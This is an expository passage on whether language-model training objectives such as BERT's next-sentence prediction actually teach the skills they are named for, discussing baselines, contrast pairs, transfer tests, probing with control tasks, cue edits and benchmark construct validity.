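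A model can gain more by going beyond shortcuts in masked language modeling (MLM) than in NSP. In "The dog chased the cat, so the ____ ran up a tree", a model that knows only which words occur has little reason to prefer "cat" to "dog". If the two are otherwise equally likely, using word order saves one bit. A 128-token input has about 19 hidden positions, so if this happens at one in 20 of them, word order would save about 0.95 bits per input, nearly seven times as much as coherence could save in NSP. BERT's training averages the MLM loss over hidden positions, so these savings don't count seven times as much at each step, but the model gets many more examples from which to learn to use word order.

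There is some direct evidence that models predict text less well from shallow cues alone. Sinha and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises with the average prediction loss, on normal text. It was lowest for the model trained on normal text and rose steadily as the training text kept less of the original order. Part of this increase may occur only because normal text is unfamiliar to models trained on shuffled sentences. A model trained on normal text without position information avoids that problem, and its perplexity was the highest of all, even above that of the model trained on random words. This suggests that its training went badly for other reasons too.

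*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports a simpler check for next-token prediction, which shuffles the text before a token and measures the model's loss on that token alone. The results showed that the model's predictions depend on the order of the earlier words.

The number of possible answers matters less than how the wrong ones differ from the right one. SOP is also a yes-or-no task, but topic does not help solve it. Placing image patches has eight possible answers, yet in some photographs the colour fringes were enough to identify the right one. NSP ran out of training signal unusually easily because its label was binary and its negative examples nearly always differed in topic.

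If shallow cues leave error that a model could remove, a model that uses only those cues cannot reach the lowest possible loss. Training may still not find a better solution. In the path task, the models failed to learn the first token even though the loss on it stayed high.

A model can also have a low average loss and still fail at something important. In a graph with two arms of 100 nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the rest has an average loss of only 0.007 nats per token, but it chooses the wrong path half the time. In ordinary text, much of the remaining error may concern names, dates and facts, so a model's loss can keep falling for a long time without the model getting any better at grammar or planning.

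## How can one test whether a model has the skill its objective names?

A high score on a training task is good evidence of the skill in the task's name only if the model could not have reached that score another way. In next-sentence prediction (NSP), a model could reach a high score by comparing topics. Five kinds of test can give better evidence, though all of them can mislead: a baseline that lacks the information the skill needs, examples on which the shortcut and the skill give different answers, transfer to a task that isolates the skill, a probe of the network's internal representations, and edits that change one cue at a time.

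### From a task's name to a skill

Researchers name a task after a skill, a model does well on the task, and readers conclude that the model has the skill. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model scores well on the task.
2. A model without the skill could not score that well.
3. A model that uses the skill on this task can also use it elsewhere.

BERT's accuracy of 97–98% on NSP does not show that it can judge coherence, because a network that only compares topics could also get nearly every pair right. If BERT relied on topic alone, it may have no skill at judging coherence to use on other tasks.

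Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised programmers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe parts of a program by the abilities the programmers hoped to create. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), extended the criticism to tests that researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. She blames such names for headlines like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

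NSP sounds less like a test of understanding when it is renamed G0034. A reader told that BERT scores 97–98% on G0034 will ask what the task is, and it is telling adjacent passages from passages of two different documents. Few people would infer from this description that BERT understands reference or cause. Devlin and colleagues offered more than the name, since they also reported downstream results, but those results measured whether the training helped, not what BERT learned from it.

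### A baseline that lacks the information

A baseline can show how well a model could score without the skill. For NSP, the baseline could be a classifier that ignores word order. Another baseline reads only the second segment, so any score above 50% would come from clues within that segment, such as a typical opening sentence.

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier without word order scored 94% and BERT 97.5% on the same pairs. The classifier would have achieved 93% of BERT's advantage over guessing:

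$$\frac{94-50}{97.5-50}\approx 0.93$$

The most useful pairs to examine would be the 6% that the baseline got wrong. BERT gets only 2.5 of every 100 pairs wrong, so it would be right on at least 3.5 of those six. Detecting coherence might explain that, but so might a better topic check that connects "hive" with "honey".

A strong baseline shows that the task does not require the skill, but not how BERT solved it. A weak baseline does not show that the task requires the skill, because a better shortcut might have scored higher. As a related check, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends separately measuring how well a model does on any subtask that the benchmark involves but is not meant to test.

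### Pairs on which topic and coherence disagree

A test can separate topic from coherence by including pairs that have one without the other. In these invented examples, segment A is always "Tomas put the loaf in the oven at six." The topic rule accepts a pair if both segments share a topic. The last column continues the illustrative 98% example, in which the topic rule gives the wrong answer for 2% of NSP pairs.

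| Segment B | Same topic? | Coherent? | Accuracy of the topic rule | Share of NSP pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He took it out when the crust was brown." | Yes | Yes | 100% | 49% |
| "Next he mixed the flour and yeast for it." | Yes | No | 0% | 1% |
| "While he waited, he rang his sister about the lawsuit." | No | Yes | 0% | 1% |
| "The senate ratified the treaty in 1848." | No | No | 100% | 49% |

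The topic rule scores 98% on the NSP mixture but 50% on a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of pair. A network that also got half of the disagreeing pairs right would gain only one point on the NSP mixture, reaching 99%, but 25 points on the balanced test, reaching 75%.

Let *w* be the share of pairs on which topic and coherence disagree. Overall accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-w)\,a_{\text{agree}} + w\,a_{\text{disagree}}$$

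With *w* = 0.02, a network can reach 97.5% accuracy by getting every disagreeing pair wrong and 99.5% of the others right, or by getting every disagreeing pair right and 97.4% of the others. BERT's published accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how well it handles the disagreeing pairs. HANS applies the same principle to inference by testing models on sentences that share their words but not their meaning.

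The test needs all four kinds of pair, because a network that accepts every pair would get the lawsuit sentence right and one that rejects every pair would get the flour sentence right. Hand-written pairs can introduce new shortcuts, for instance if most of the coherent changes of subject begin with "While he waited".

Errors on the disagreeing pairs don't prove that the network missed the connection either, since a topic mismatch may have outweighed it. Comparing probabilities would be more informative. If the network consistently gave sentences like the one about the lawsuit a higher probability than sentences like the one about the senate, something besides broad topic would be affecting its output.

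### Transfer to a task that isolates the skill

A network that has a skill should be able to use it on a different task that requires the skill and offers no shortcut. The ALBERT comparison tested this, and the NSP network scored 52.0% on sentence order. But the comparison probably used the existing classifier unchanged, so the network could not adapt to the new task.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test that does let the network adapt. They fine-tune a pretrained model on many small artificial datasets and look at how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the state behind its training data, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, its extrapolations should depend on that state.

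Let *φ*(*x*) be the state that an input *x* leads to, and *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. For yes-or-no predictions, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. Both need to be high, because a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB.

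The researchers trained several networks to predict moves in the board game Othello. At least about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. After fine-tuning on random yes-or-no labels for boards, however, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the same architecture without pretraining. Pretraining raised R-IB in the four other architectures but lowered D-IB in all five.

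One reason seems to be that the networks grouped different boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the information that helped lower its training loss, much as a network trained on next-sentence prediction might encode a passage's topic but not its argument.

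In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of the next position were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions explain all the variation). They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got five different formulas from five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's law. One made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

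In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It did so only roughly, as a linear readout of position from the released network's vectors had an *R*² of 0.86.

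Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, it represented the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network with the longer context had learned something closer to Kepler's geometry than to Newton's mechanics, and it predicted distant positions more accurately.

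Two positions come close to forcing the network to compute the force. For a small time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + \frac{F_t}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

and the term with the force *F<sub>t</sub>* is the only one the network cannot read directly from its input. The result shows that prediction can lead a transformer to represent force when the task leaves few alternatives. It doesn't answer the original criticism in full, because its evidence comes from probes of the network's representations and not from adaptation to new tasks.

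To test NSP, a researcher could train two copies of BERT on identical segment pairs, one with the NSP loss and one without, then fine-tune both on a few hundred on-topic pairs, some coherent and some not. If the NSP copy did clearly better, that would be evidence that the loss had taught it something about coherence. The control copy is essential because fine-tuning can itself teach the skill. A poor result might only mean that there were too few examples or that the new format was too unfamiliar.

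### Probes and control tasks

Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that takes a frozen network's vectors as input, to predict from BERT's vector *C* whether two segments are in order.

The difficulty is that the probe also learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the representation and how much from the probe itself. They probed ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Cat" might have label 12 wherever it occurs. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

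| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the largest learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as it learns parts of speech, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

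A probe for coherence might succeed by reading the topic match from *C*, so a control for NSP should mainly target topic rather than memorised words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds controls around a single cue in this way, using the position of an internal state in a chain of reasoning. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves only what position alone can predict. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. The NSP equivalent would shuffle coherence labels among pairs with the same degree of topic match. If a probe did as well on the shuffled labels as on the true ones, it would have found only topic.

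*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that representations cannot contain the information the task needs. The objection has some force, since a random label depends on the word's identity, which most representations record. In the paper's experiments, a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech also scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the representations. This accounts for how hard the labels are to learn, without the tuning that selective probes require.

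Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several descriptions of the state can be read from a network, probing cannot determine which one the network uses. Finding information about order in BERT's vectors also would not prove that NSP training produced it, since ELMo did almost as well without any sentence task.

### Changing one cue at a time

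To find out which information affects the output, a researcher can change one cue and measure how the prediction moves. The pair "Anna missed the last ferry. She slept in the waiting room" allows these edits:

| Edit | What it weakens or breaks | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| "waiting room" becomes "spare bedroom" | The topic match with "ferry" | Reference and a plausible cause |
| "She" becomes "It" | Reference | The topic match |
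| "missed" becomes "caught" | The cause | The topic match and reference |

If BERT's probability of "is next" fell after the change to "spare bedroom" but not after the change to "caught", its classifier would be relying more on topic than on cause for this pair. Making such edits to many pairs would be the most direct way to find out which cues BERT uses.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model did so reliably, but in its training data some actors' names appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing an actor's name with one from the opposite group often reversed the classification, even though the reviewer's opinion had not changed.

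An edit usually changes more than the property being tested. "It slept in the waiting room" breaks the reference, but it is also an unusual sentence, and that alone may change the network's output. An equally unusual edit that keeps the reference intact can serve as a control.

If removing a cue doesn't change the answer, the result is also hard to interpret, because a network may have several cues for the same answer. Suppose that a shared name and related vocabulary each add 3 to the log-odds of "is next", and that nothing else matters. The probability is 0.998 with both cues and 0.953 with one, so removing either leaves the answer unchanged, although the network uses both. In this case, measuring log-odds instead of answers would reveal the drop from 6 to 3.

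Interventions inside a network face the same problem. GPT-2 has components that copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and when researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers compensate. Removing one internal direction and seeing no effect does not prove that the network could do without the information, a point *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

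### Large models that define concepts they misapply

Examinations for people depend on a similar inference. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one and write one, so a few good questions are enough. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when the inference is valid for a language model. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F<sub>h</sub>* the set of all interpretations that people actually have, including mistaken ones. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

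$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. But a model whose misunderstandings lie outside *F<sub>h</sub>*, the set of human interpretations, can answer them all correctly and still misapply the concept, a failure that the researchers call a potemkin. NSP has a similar weakness. A person who got 98% of the pairs right would probably have followed the text, but a network could get the same score without following it.

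In one paper, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing a new example and 40% of those that involved editing one. For recognising examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, which is an error rate of about 27% because there were two possible answers.

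The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples. On a similar scale, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks, so consistency does not guarantee that a model has the concept right.

One objection is that a definition alone is too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that these predicted later success only modestly better. A second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they give no human failure rate. This gap matters because the argument depends on a difference between models and people. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current systems,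 though the logical point does not depend on those rates.

### Does a test measure what it claims to?

Psychologists call this question construct validity. A test has it if the score is good evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

- 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
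- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

One weakness of the review is that two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The review's recommendations fit NSP well, although NSP is a training task and not a benchmark. They include defining the skill precisely, identifying its components and measuring each one separately, whereas NSP uses a single label for topic, reference, order and cause. The review also describes discriminant validity, which requires that a test not correlate with tests of unrelated skills. If NSP accuracy across many networks rose with skill at sorting news by subject but not with skill at ordering sentences, NSP would fail as a measure of coherence.

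Two recent studies use narrower tests. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) tests how well models judge which events are plausible, which is one component of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Language models that perform well overall were inconsistent in these judgements. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests whether a model's answers about other people's minds are consistent with each other. If GPT-4o infers from a character's choice of film that she likes action films, its predictions of her later choices should depend on the same preference. GPT-4o's answers matched human judgements within one kind of scenario but did not carry over to another. Narrow tests are easier to interpret, but they support conclusions only about the component they measure.

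### A shortcut does not prove that the skill is absent

A model that uses a shortcut may also have a better method. Queloz and Beckmann call it the heuristic exclusion fallacy to infer from the shortcut that the model has nothing better. Their example is how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is around 92, and another works out from the final digits that it ends in 5. Neither part could do the sum alone, but together they give 95. A topic check could likewise be part of a sound method for judging whether one passage follows another, in which reference and order decide the cases that topic leaves open.

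A model may also fail a test of a skill it has. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the turns of Manhattan taxis. It nearly always predicted legal turns but did badly when forced to take detours, so they concluded that it had not come close to recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in the network's internal activity and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on unfamiliar routes. In another study, language models failed at balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

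Queloz and Beckmann raise the same objection to the potemkin study. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and spot a failed rhyme, so it had some of the relevant knowledge even though its poem was bad. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that inferring a missing ability from one kind of failure makes sense only if abilities are all or nothing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also rejects the argument that a model cannot understand anything because its objective is to predict the next token. By the same reasoning, the planning failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found in next-token prediction does not show that every model trained this way cannot plan.

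This defence goes too far if it attributes every failure to a hidden skill that the model did not use, because then no test could count against the claim that the model has the skill. The taxi and bracket studies avoid this problem by offering positive evidence. In the taxi study, researchers could recover a map, and in the bracket study, an intervention restored performance. Nobody seems to have produced comparable evidence that NSP taught BERT about coherence. A skill that does not affect a model's answers is also of little use to someone who has to rely on them.

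An objective that produces a useful model has not necessarily taught the skill it names. The Quick Thoughts variant helped BERT more than sentence ordering did, although a network could probably solve it largely by topic. Success at the named skill also does not guarantee better results on other tasks. CONPONO beat the model trained on sentence order at tests of discourse, but not at RTE.
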